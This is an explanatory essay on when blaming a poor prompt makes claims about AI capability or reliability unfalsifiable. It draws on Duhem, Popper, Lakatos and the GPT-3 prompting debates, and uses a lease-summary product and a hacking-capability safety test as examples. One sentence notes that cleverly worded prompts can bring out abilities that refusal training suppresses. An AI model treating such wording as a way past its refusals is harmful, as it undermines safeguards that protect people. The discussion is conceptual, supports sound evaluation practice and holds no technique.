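# When blaming the user's prompt makes claims about AI reliability unfalsifiable

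## What does it mean to blame the prompt?

Blaming the prompt means attributing a bad result from an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the user's instructions rather than to the system. People give systems such as chatbots these instructions, called prompts, in ordinary language, and the result depends partly on how good the instructions are. Sellers and admirers of AI products often blame the prompt when a product disappoints. Critics of safety testing make a similar argument when a test finds no dangerous ability in a system, saying that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out. Such a reply may well be true, but it may also be a way of keeping a belief whatever happens. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to tell the difference.

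Suppose a company sells a program that summarises contracts. A small property firm gives it forty leases, typing "Summarise this lease" each time, and nine of the summaries leave out the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early. When the firm complains, the seller replies that the request was too vague, and that a customer who cares about early termination should ask about it.

Suppose a safety group wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into computer networks. The group gives the model fifty practice break-ins, the model completes none, and the group reports that the model has no dangerous hacking skill. A critic points out that the model had one attempt at each task, a two-line instruction and no hacking tools. The critic says a patient criminal would get better results from the model.

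### Why the wording matters

The model in both stories is a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The prompt is everything that goes into the model on a given occasion. In the lease case, that means the three words the customer typed, the lease, and the hidden instructions that the seller, as operator of the product, puts before every request. So the customer isn't always responsible for a bad prompt. The model usually runs with additional software, called the scaffold, which gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, whether through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The critic of the hacking test suspects an elicitation gap, which is a difference between the performance the test got from the model and the performance a better effort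 would get.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a language model's answer because of how the model generates text. The model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. From all the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. The prompt is the start of this text, so changing one word in it changes the input to every later calculation. The effect is usually slight, but sometimes it changes the choice of an early token, and the rest of the answer then differs because each choice affects the ones after it.

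Only some weaknesses in a prompt reflect on the person who wrote it. A prompt may lack information. "Summarise this lease" leaves out whether the reader is a landlord, a tenant or a bank, and a human clerk given the same note might also omit the termination clause. Other prompts contain all the information but in a form that happens to work badly, perhaps because the question comes before the lease instead of after it, which a clerk would hardly notice. A prompt can also demand an immediate answer when the model would do better to write out some intermediate steps first, since it could then use them to calculate the answer. Finally, the software commonly picks among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good summary one time and a poor one the next.

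All this makes the seller's reply believable. A bad prompt can ruin a capable model's output, but anyone can blame the prompt after any failure.

### Duhem's problem

The same problem arises in physics. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no physics experiment tests a single hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to combine it with others, such as hypotheses about how the instruments work or what else is acting on the apparatus. If the predicted event does not occur, at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but the experiment does not show which.

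Philosophers call the added assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the example of an astronomer who relies on optics to interpret what a telescope shows. Optics is not part of the astronomical theory, and an astronomer using a different instrument would rely on other assumptions.

The logic fits in a few lines. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, starts from the simple pattern of refutation, which logicians call modus tollens:

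If H, then O. But not O. Therefore not H.

H is a hypothesis and O is something one can observe. Gillies thinks that a few laws of physics really are open to refutation in this way, such as Kepler's law that a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus: plot enough positions that lie on no such ellipse, and the law is false. Newton's theory is different. Its three laws of motion and its law of gravity do not by themselves imply that any planet will be anywhere. An astronomer has to add that only gravity acts on the planets, that the sun is far heavier than they are, and so on. With T for the theory and A for all these auxiliaries, the pattern becomes:

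If T and A, then O. But not O. Therefore not both T and A.

T may be false, or A, or both. Logic goes no further than that.

Duhem's example came from optics. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Arago concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem thought this was rash, because the measurement counted against the whole system that Newton and his successors had built around the particles, and physicists who cared enough could have built another particle optics that agreed with the result. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from disorders of the whole body.

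In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that we can keep any statement if we are willing to change enough of our other beliefs. Textbooks combine the two names in the "Duhem-Quine thesis", but Gillies objects that this obscures a disagreement about how many assumptions a test involves. The astronomers who worked on the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but none about the habits of honey bees. Gillies proposes a more modest version of the Duhem-Quine thesis: high-level theories can be tested only in groups, the groups are limited in practice, and it is often unreasonable to keep a statement even when logic allows it. The modest version is the useful one for prompts, because a failed summary has a short list of possible causes that a person can check.

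### Neptune and Vulcan

The orbit of Uranus is the standard example of a rescue that worked. Uranus did not follow the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, so either the theory or one of the auxiliary assumptions was false. Adams and Le Verrier, working independently, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated the position and mass an eighth planet would need to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Galle searched for it from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted place.

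Mercury's orbit did not fit either. The point where Mercury comes nearest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, and it was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and proposed a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Many astronomers reported seeing it, as Gershman recounts, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it does not. In 1898 Newcomb put the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit at about 41 seconds of arc per century, give or take two, or less than an eightieth of a degree. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, gives just under 43 seconds.

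Nobody could have known in advance which of the two cases would need a new theory of gravity. It was Mercury's, although, as Gillies remarks, so small a discrepancy must have looked like a matter for some minor adjustment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* concludes that Duhem's problem is a real one for working scientists and not only a puzzle for philosophers. The more important lesson for prompts is that saving a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption is not in itself a fault. Le Verrier did this in both cases, and there was nothing improper about it either time.

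Writers disagree about whether to call such a move ad hoc. Gershman applies the term to any unconfirmed assumption designed to account for a failed prediction, and so counts Neptune as a classic example. A narrower definition, which is more helpful here, covers only assumptions that people adopt solely to save a claim and that have no independent support or checkable consequences. Neither Neptune nor Vulcan was ad hoc in this narrower sense, because astronomers could look for each proposed planet.

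Duhem argued that when logic cannot show which assumption is at fault, scientists must rely on "good sense", a trained judgment that works without strict rules. Biot, for example, had defended the particle theory of light for years with one correction after another, but gave it up after Foucault's measurement, though logic did not oblige him to. This answer is weak, as Duhem's own career shows. By his own argument Newton's mechanics was provisional, yet in 1915 he rejected Einstein's replacement for it in violent terms. Duhem also warned that nothing disturbs good sense more than passions and interests, and that vanity makes people too indulgent towards their own system and too severe towards a rival's. His warning also applies to a seller judging whether the product or the customer was at fault, who has money at stake as well as vanity.

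### Falsifiability and the protective belt

Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Adler's theory could explain any behavior. A man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one would both, on Adler's account, be making up for a sense of inferiority. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the sun, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have shown otherwise. Popper concluded that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A falsifiable claim may still be true, and no one may ever have made such an observation. Popper accepted that an ad hoc assumption can always save a theory, but said that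 adding one means "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status".

Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought that this condemned too much good science. He described a research programme as a hard core of central claims, which its followers have decided not to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust or replace when a prediction fails. He used to tell students about an imaginary planet that strays from its Newtonian path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it. When no telescope finds the small planet, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite records no cloud, the Newtonian questions the theory behind its instruments, but never Newton's theory itself. Each step led to something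 new that people could check, and Lakatos thought this separated a healthy programme from one whose followers are merely stubborn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how Popper and Lakatos interpreted the discovery of Neptune in opposite ways. For Popper, the search for the planet was a critical test that Newton's theory could have failed but passed. Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would surely have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or something else that hid the planet, and kept Newton's theory. Popper came to accept that changing auxiliary hypotheses is an ordinary part of science, and tried to distinguish honest repairs from ad hoc ones. The two still agreed on a good deal, since neither held that every rescue of a theory is legitimate or that none is.

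Lakatos also discusses a case from chemistry that is closer to blaming the prompt than either planet is. In 1815 Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. He knew that many measured weights were not, and he attributed this to impure samples. Chemists who believed him tried to purify the samples, and improved the methods of purification in the process. By 1860 one of them, Stas, had concluded that Prout's claim had no foundation, while others carried on. It became clear only in the twentieth century that chlorine, for example, has an atomic weight of about 35.5 because it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a mass close to a whole number. No chemist of Prout's day could have separated them. Blaming an impure sample is much like blaming a bad prompt. Both attribute a failure to the conditions of the test, which is useful if people then improve those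 conditions.

### The seller and the critic again

The lease case fits the pattern. The claim is that the program summarises leases well, and the auxiliary is that the prompt was good enough. If both were true, the summaries would contain the termination clause. Nine of them omitted it, so at least one of the two is false. The property firm rejects the claim and the seller rejects the auxiliary, and neither has made a mistake in logic.

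In the hacking test, the hypothesis is that the model has the dangerous skill. If it does, and the elicitation was good enough, it should complete at least some of the fifty break-ins. It completed none, so the safety group concludes that the skill is absent. The critic answers that the elicitation may have been poor, which leaves the question open. The critic only has to claim that fifty failures of this kind don't rule out the skill, not that the model has it.

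Both cases depend on the assumption that the prompt or elicitation was good enough for the test to count, which we can call the adequacy assumption. The property firm and the safety group need it as much as the seller and the critic do, because without it their results would not bear on the model's abilities at all. It is therefore more than an excuse that the seller and the critic bring in. Duhem similarly argued that a physicist who is sure which hypothesis an experiment has refuted is also vouching for all the other hypotheses, and that the conclusion deserves exactly as much trust as they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) finds something paradoxical in this double role of auxiliary hypotheses, which connect a theory with experience and also insulate it from refutation.

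The adequacy assumption is one of several auxiliaries. The software may have garbled the scanned leases before the model received them, whoever marked the summaries may have marked them wrongly, or the nine failures may have been bad luck in the random choice of tokens. Blaming the prompt means choosing one explanation over the others, and that choice needs a reason. How strongly a failure should count against each assumption is a question about probabilities, which the bare pattern leaves out.

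This position is better than Duhem's in one respect, because anyone can keep the model fixed, change the prompt and run it again. Nobody can yet open a large model and check the part that summarises leases as a watchmaker checks a wheel. If the new prompt works, and chance has been ruled out, the old prompt was at fault. If it fails, blaming the model still requires the adequacy assumption, now applied to the new prompt.

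What counts as "good enough" also depends on the kind of claim at issue. A capability claim is that a model can do a task under some suitable conditions, for example that the model in the lease program can produce a complete summary with the right instructions and perhaps several attempts. A reliability claim is that a system succeeds at a stated rate for stated users and tasks, for example that 95 of every 100 summaries will contain the termination clause when office staff type their requests in their own words. An inability claim is that a model cannot do a task, however anyone prompts it.

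Everyday speech blurs these kinds of claim. "It can summarise your leases" is strictly a capability claim, but a customer about to pay for the product will naturally hear a promise of reliability. The safety group's statement that the model has no dangerous hacking skill is an inability claim. If the group had written that the model completed none of fifty tasks, with one attempt at each and no tools, it would have reported its result, and the critic could have fully agreed.

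## When does blaming the prompt make a claim impossible to refute?

Whether "the prompt was poor" is a fair reply depends on what the speaker had claimed before the failure. Capability, inability and reliability claims have different logical forms, and the form decides what evidence could count against each. With X for the task:

Capability: there is at least one prompt with which the model does X.

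Inability: there is no prompt with which the model does X.

Reliability: on prompts drawn at random from population D, the model does X at a rate of at least r.

A single prompt that gets a complete summary of a lease proves the capability claim, which is that such a prompt exists. No number of failures refutes the claim, because the next prompt might work even after a thousand have failed. The inability claim denies that any such prompt exists, so one success refutes it and no number of failures proves it.

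A tester cannot try every prompt in practice, though it is possible in principle. The number of possible prompts is finite because a model accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, made from a fixed vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of just twenty tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

One success isn't enough to show that a model has a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It would eventually produce a perfect lease summary, but nobody would say it can summarise leases. A sensible capability claim is therefore that some prompt gets the model to summarise leases reliably, over many leases. Proving this takes repeated trials with the same prompt,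 and refuting it is still hopeless because there is always another prompt to try.

### Testing a rate

The reliability claim is different because sampling can provide evidence for or against it. Suppose the seller claims that at least 99 of every 100 summaries contain the termination clause. A tester draws 300 requests at random from those that real customers send, together with their leases, and finds no omissions. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − f)^300, which is about 0.049 when f is 1%. A product that failed at least 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty, so statisticians would say that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials without an omission would only put the rate below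 about 10%.

Sampling can also refute a claim about reliability. The property firm found nine omissions in forty leases. If the seller had promised 95 complete summaries in every 100, the firm should have expected about two. The chance of nine or more would be roughly 1 in 7,700, so bad luck is not a believable explanation.

The firm's test used forty leases but only one wording, so it refutes the promise only for customers who type "Summarise this lease". The seller may answer that most customers write fuller requests. That is a reasonable answer, because the seller can look at what customers type and count how many do.

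### How the claim changes after a failure

More often the seller says, "It can do this. You just have to ask about early termination," then types a better prompt and gets a complete summary. This proves the capability claim, which the firm never disputed. But the firm bought the product because of the reliability claim. The seller has stopped defending that claim without withdrawing it, and will probably repeat it at the next sales meeting.

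The word "can" makes the change easy to miss. Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can do something from the claim that certain users can do it with the model. The firm's complaint is about what users can do, because its staff can't get complete summaries out of the product. A prompt that only the seller's engineers would think of doesn't resolve that complaint.

People switch between the two claims without meaning to deceive anyone. An enthusiast's blog post, *GPT-3* (2020), told readers that they needed no technical knowledge to use OpenAI's new language model. The next paragraph warned readers not to conclude from a failure that the task was beyond the model, because all a failure shows is that one prompt was unsuccessful. The warning is correct about capability, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise before it. If using the model takes no special knowledge, an ordinary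 person's prompt ought to work.

### Putting a limit on the effort

Claims about what an AI can or can't do become testable once they specify how much time and how many prompts are allowed. The seller might say that any of its trained consultants can, within one hour and using at most twenty prompts, find one that gets the termination clause into at least 95 of 100 new leases. If a consultant fails to find one within those limits, the claim is false. The seller can hardly blame the consultant's prompting, because the claim covered any of its trained consultants.

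The safety group could say that a team of three experienced hackers, with two weeks and $10,000 of computing, would not get the model to complete any of the fifty break-ins. One successful team would refute this claim. Failures would also support it by a measurable amount, because the group can sample teams much as a tester samples prompts. If ten teams drawn from the same pool all fail, the chance that another such team would succeed is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting the figure below 5% would be expensive, because it would take 59 teams, all of them failing.

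Further training can be budgeted in the same way. Harding and Sharadin say that, strictly speaking, a model with more training is a new model. But they accept that if a very small amount of training brings out a skill, the original model probably had it already, and they suggest measuring how hard a skill is to elicit by the amount of computation needed.

### Criteria for a bad rescue

Suppose the seller made a testable claim, the product failed the test, and the seller blames the prompt. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell a good defense of this kind from a bad one.

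Popper required assumptions to be independently testable. He considered an assumption ad hoc if it could be tested only against the evidence that led someone to propose it. Suppose a program summarizes a lease poorly and someone blames the prompt. If they say only that the prompt was poor, their claim is ad hoc, because the poor summary is the only evidence for it. The claim becomes independently testable if they specify that the prompt was poor because it did not mention termination, since anyone can then add the missing words and run the program on forty new leases.

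Some contrived assumptions are testable too. The philosopher Schindler discusses the best-known example in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but Michelson and Morley could not detect the earth's motion through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the ether by supposing that moving objects contract by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial. Popper used the contraction as his example of an untestable rescue, but he conceded the point after Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it had a testable consequence, which an experiment by Kennedy and Thorndike had contradicted. An excuse can therefore be testable and still be a bad one, especially if the person who offers it never runs the test.

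Lakatos called a research programme progressive while its adjustments keep producing new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating once its followers merely patch it after each surprise. He was judging a whole series of adjustments, so his test suits the vendor's case, where a customer with a troublesome product usually hears a series of explanations. For example, the vendor might advise the firm to mention termination, a month later to put the question after the lease, and then to split long leases in two. If each piece of advice improves the summaries of leases that nobody had looked at when the vendor gave it, the vendor is learning how the product works. The advice is only a patch if it repairs just the lease that caused the complaint and the next batch goes wrong in some other way.

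Blaming the prompt has sometimes led to progress. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) describes how telling models to think step by step let them solve whole categories of mathematical and reasoning problems that they had otherwise failed. People who had blamed the earlier prompts could then point to a general remedy.

Many philosophers look for independent support for an assumption that explains a failure, meaning evidence other than the failure itself. Schindler thinks this is not enough, and borrows the example of a creationist who explains some awkward fossils by saying that God put them in the rocks, perhaps to test our faith. If that claim covers all fossils, every fossil found later seems to support it, yet it is as ad hoc as ever. Schindler grants that one could question how independent such support is. A seller who believes that bad prompts cause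 all failures is in the same position, because each new complaint will look like another bad prompt. Better support would come from evidence that could have turned out otherwise, such as a comparison of omission rates for short and detailed requests.

Under Schindler's own criterion, coherence, an assumption is ad hoc if neither the theory it saves nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. For example, Mercury never appears more than about 28 degrees from the sun, and Venus never more than about 47. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the centre, accounted for this with a special rule that kept the centre of each planet's small circle on the line between earth and sun, but nothing else in their system gave a reason for the rule. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit closer to the sun than the earth does, so they can never appear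 far from it.

Blaming the prompt is consistent with what is known about language models, because their output does depend on wording. That is a reason to expect some prompts to fail, but the seller also needs a reason to think this particular prompt was bad. The claim the seller is defending may even be a reason to think the prompt was fine. If the seller advertised that office staff can ask for summaries in their own words, the product should handle "Summarise this lease", so blaming that prompt contradicts the advertisement.

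The bare excuse seems to lack a diagnosis. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, discusses the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit, where at least five people died in August 1951 after eating bread. Somebody who holds that all bread nourishes could save the generalisation by making an exception for that village in that month. The exception would be true, but it wouldn't explain the deaths. If the bread contained ergot, which is a poison, then we know what was wrong with the bread and why it mattered. "Your prompt was bad" only makes an exception for the case that failed. To explain the failure, the seller would have to say what was wrong with the prompt and why that makes the program leave out termination clauses.

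The bare excuse, calling a prompt bad because the output was bad, has its closest parallel in magic. *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) describes healing rituals that are supposed to work only if the healer performs them correctly. Believers judge the performance partly by whether the patient recovers, so no failed cure can count against the ritual.

Boudry gives two further warning signs: nothing limits when people may use the excuse, and they use it only after failures. An astrologer whose forecast from a birth date goes wrong may bring up the moment of conception, having never mentioned it while the forecasts were coming true. The seller should worry about this, because the same three words that produced nine bad summaries also produced thirty-one good ones. The seller has to explain why a bad prompt would work so often. The explanation may be, for instance, that the nine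 leases put the clause in a schedule at the back.

### The dispute over "ad hoc"

Some writers doubt that calling a hypothesis "ad hoc" identifies a real fault. The historian Gerald Holton noticed that scientists who call a hypothesis ad hoc also tend to call it artificial or contrived, and that these judgments vary from person to person and over time. Hunt concluded in 2012 that there are "only hypotheses—full stop". Schindler replies that scientists plainly regard ad hoc hypotheses as defective, and that if they were wrong to do so, anyone could patch up any theory without objection. When scientists disagree about a case, some of them may be mistaken.

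Those who think "ad hoc" can be defined disagree about the definition and even about the examples. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, calls a hypothesis ad hoc when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it, even though the core theory, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence together do not entail it. In 1900 Planck introduced a new constant to account for the radiation from hot bodies. Schindler considers this an ad hoc move that turned out well, while Scott denies that it was ad hoc, on the grounds that the known facts left Planck no other value to choose. Both deny that the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc, although it counts as ad hoc in Gershman's broader usage. One of Scott's clear cases is du Toit's proposal that radioactive heat melts the ocean floor and lets the continents move, which was meant to rescue the theory of continental drift. Geologists now accept a version of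 that theory, so even if everyone agreed that a hypothesis was ad hoc, this would not show that the theory it rescued was false.

Scott also rejects any definition of "ad hoc" that depends on motive. Two imaginary scientists, Kevin and Brian, propose the same hypothesis on the same evidence, Kevin because it makes new predictions and Brian because the President will fund anything that saves the old theory. It would be odd if the hypothesis were sound when Kevin proposed it and ad hoc when Brian did. Boudry agrees that a motive doesn't make a rescue invalid, but thinks a strong wish to save a theory is a fair reason for suspicion. This seems right for sellers, since a salesman's commission is a reason to insist on a rerun even though it isn't evidence that the prompt was good.

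Surprisingly, the seller's excuse that the prompt was inadequate is not ad hoc by Scott's definition. The seller claims that the program gives complete summaries whenever the prompt is adequate. If we accept that claim, and also assume that the scans were clean, the firm marked the summaries correctly, and nothing else went wrong, then the nine summaries that lacked the clause logically imply that the prompt was inadequate. The same reasoning would clear the excuse of being ad hoc even if the program were worthless. Rather than argue over whether the excuse is ad hoc, a customer does better to ask the seller what, apart from the bad summaries, shows that the prompt was bad, and what result would show that it was good.

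### What if the model did not "try"?

Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account of capability, which also lets us state the excuse more precisely. They think most researchers use a simple definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the method of picking tokens.

They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who tells Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has memorised these particular vases, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to everything will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without doing any addition. One real example is BERT, an earlier language model, which scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as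 answering yes when the two statements shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X. By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, not that the model has a will. They suggest testing this by changing the input. The output should change if the change matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. Changing 23 to 24 should change the sum, but writing "plus" for "+" should not. In the lease case, changing the rent should change the rent in the summary, while adding "please" to the request should make no real difference. An output can pass this test and still be wrong, in which case the model tried and failed.

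On this account, worked examples in a prompt may get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason in steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly stops it from attempting them, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still bring out the ability.

Harding and Sharadin propose that testers discard every output that was not an attempt and calculate the success rate from the rest. This leaves a loophole. If the seller discards the nine bad summaries on the ground that the program wasn't really trying, the score becomes thirty-one out of thirty-one. Anyone who treats every bad output as a failure to try can conclude that any model can do anything. A model that always refuses is an extreme case, because it never tries and so never fails an attempt. Harding and Sharadin recognise this problem, which philosophers raised long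 ago about similar definitions of human ability. To fix it, they suggest requiring that the model could succeed through an action that is practically available to it, meaning one it has a reasonable probability of producing.

They close most of the loophole by having testers register in advance their test for whether the model was trying. The test must ignore whether the output was right, and testers must apply it to good and bad outputs alike. For the nine bad summaries, testers could change the rent, the dates and the tenant's name in each lease. If the summaries change to match, the program was summarising, and the omissions count as failed attempts. Testers should also report how many outputs they discarded, since Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a success rate when the model tried on only a narrow range of cases. A customer may reasonably count the discarded outputs anyway,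 because someone who paid for a summary and got a refusal still has no summary.

The words "some conditions" leave another loophole. Under the procedure, testers judge the model unable if it fails under all of the several sets of conditions they tried, but a sceptic can always propose another set. The condition about trying rules out only certain tricks, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. The remedy is again to limit the conditions beforehand. Harding and Sharadin do this for what they call deployment-specific abilities, where the tester uses the kinds of query the model will receive in use and varies only what users can control, which on a typical website is just the prompt. If the claim also specifies who will write the prompts and how often they must succeed, it becomes a claim about reliability.

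### The argument over GPT-3

An instructive public quarrel about blaming the prompt began in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI was letting selected people try GPT-3. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had been using it to write poems and parodies, and summed up the experience in a slogan: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern cared about whether any prompt worked. This is openly a capability claim, and its logic is sound as long as the successes are genuine. In a July post preserved in the discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), Gwern reported eventually finding a prompt and settings that worked in the overwhelming majority of apparent failures.

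Some evidence supported the slogan. OpenAI's researchers had reported that GPT-3 did worse than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Better prompts raised its score to more than 70%, compared with 85% for the best system. GPT-3 also did much better at arithmetic when people put commas in the numbers, and it translated from French better with a plain prompt containing no examples than with the researchers' ten-example prompt. In each case, somebody made a specific change to the prompt and measured a gain. Succeeding "eventually" is weaker evidence, because it allows any number of attempts, and a person who keeps trying until something works will sometimes succeed by luck.

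In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, that the model had no idea what it was talking about. According to *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, OpenAI had refused them access, so an acquaintance ran the tests, and they published all 157 results. In one test, a lawyer due in court finds his suit trousers stained but remembers that he owns a clean and very stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 continued the story by having him decide to wear it to court.

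Defenders of GPT-3 replied that the story led the model to its answer, since there is little reason to mention a bathing suit that the lawyer isn't going to wear. This is a legitimate explanation, because developers had trained GPT-3 to continue texts in a likely way, not to give sensible advice. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* objected that critics often ran the model at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. At that setting, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always be right when the software sampled several answers and ranked them. Marcus and Davis's records allow a partial check, because they also ran all but nine of their tests at a second setting with some randomness. This addresses the objection about temperature but not the one about ranking.

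The dispute resumed in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander's *My Bet* described a pattern in which critics list things a model can't do and a larger model soon does them. Alexander retried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four of them right. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that some of the examples no longer made the model fail but maintained that the general weakness remained. Davis pointed out that retesting only the failures cannot show whether the model has got worse at anything else. When telling models to think step by step became popular, Davis found a counterexample on the first attempt. Asked when a dead cow would be alive again, the model reasoned that it would take nine months.

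By then the critics had a claim as hard to refute as Gwern's. Marcus offered to bet that, with a day's unrestricted use of the upcoming GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures. "Some prompt makes the model fail" has the same form as "some prompt makes it succeed", so one example proves it and no amount of improvement refutes it. Marcus also mentioned that the developers might have added the published examples to the training data. That was possible, but outsiders could not check because the data were secret. Neither side had said how often the model should succeed, or on whose questions, so both could go on collecting examples in their favor indefinitely.

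### Do failures tell us less than successes?

Bowman, a language-model researcher at New York University and Anthropic, gave a more careful version of Gwern's view in 2023. He argued that a failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, because rewording the request often helps. One success is not strong evidence that it has the skill either, since the model may have memorised the answer or the demonstrator may have chosen the best of many outputs. Bowman trusted positive results from well-designed tests much more than negative ones, but he did not dismiss the negative ones. Researchers who had tried in good faith to get the best from the models of the time still found what looked like systematic weaknesses, even in handling negation.

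Warstadt and Bowman argued that a success proves that some neural network can do the task, whereas a failure may only reflect the present state of the technology. Piantadosi, who claimed that modern language models refute the linguist Noam Chomsky's approach to language, endorsed this argument. The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied to him in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, maintaining that failures are more informative than successes.

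Part of their case is that models pass tests by the wrong methods. One widely used grammar test includes sentences meant to show whether a model can match a verb to a distant subject. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of these sentences the subject is right next to the verb, and in all the rest the verb agrees with the leftmost noun. A model that always matched the verb to the leftmost noun would get a perfect score. On a multiple-choice test about pictures, where guessing would score 25%, models scored 52.9% when given only the answer options and 65.7% when also given the picture and the question.

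Kodner and colleagues also argue that matching behavior does not prove that two things work alike, since a digital clock and a mechanical one can look the same and show the same time. A model that behaves as people do may still work quite differently from a human mind. They consider a model's failure to behave as people do "proof positive" that the model, trained in that way, is the wrong model of human thought, but they accept that this failure does not rule out other neural networks.

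Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are testing different claims. Kodner and colleagues are testing the hypothesis that a model works as people do. This implies that the model will match people on every fair test, so a mismatch is strong evidence against the hypothesis, while no number of matches can prove it. Gwern and Bowman are asking whether a model has a skill that some prompt would bring out, and for that question a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. The linguists' point about shortcuts still applies to Gwern, because a success achieved by the wrong method proves little. But "proof positive" is too strong even for the linguists' own question. Harding and Sharadin observe that the same test conditions can hamper one model more than another, and that researchers who compare humans with animals face the same difficulty. A mismatch therefore refutes the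 hypothesis only under the adequacy assumption, that the test gave the model a fair chance.

A reliability claim has no such imbalance, because every trial from the right population counts, whether it succeeds or fails. The firm's thirty-one good summaries and nine bad ones all go into the same estimate.

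## How much should a failure count against the model?

A failure should lower confidence that the model can do the task. The size of the drop depends largely on how likely the prompt was to be good in the first place, and it can be worked out by counting cases.

For one of the nine leases whose summaries left out the termination clause, let h be the hypothesis that the model summarises the lease completely when properly prompted. Let a be the adequacy assumption, here that the prompt was good enough for a model with the ability to succeed. Suppose that before the run the property firm assigns a probability of 0.8 to h and 0.5 to a.

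Now imagine 1,000 situations that look the same to the firm as this one. In 800 of them the model has the ability. In half of those, 400, the prompt is also adequate, so the summary is complete. The firm got an incomplete summary, which rules out those 400. In 400 of the remaining 600 situations, an able model received a poor prompt, and in the other 200 the model lacks the ability. The probability of h is now 400 out of 600, or 0.67.

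The philosopher Michael Strevens published the general formula in 2001, and Gershman builds on it. Write d for the failure, P(h) for the probability of h beforehand, P(a|h) for the probability of a if h is true, and P(h|d) for the probability of h once the failure is known:

P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

The numerator is the share of situations with an able model and a poor prompt (0.4 in the example). The denominator is the share of situations consistent with the failure (0.6). The calculation is easier in odds. The firm began with odds of 4 to 1 that the model was able. Multiplying by the probability that the prompt was poor, 0.5, gives 2 to 1, which is the same probability of 0.67.

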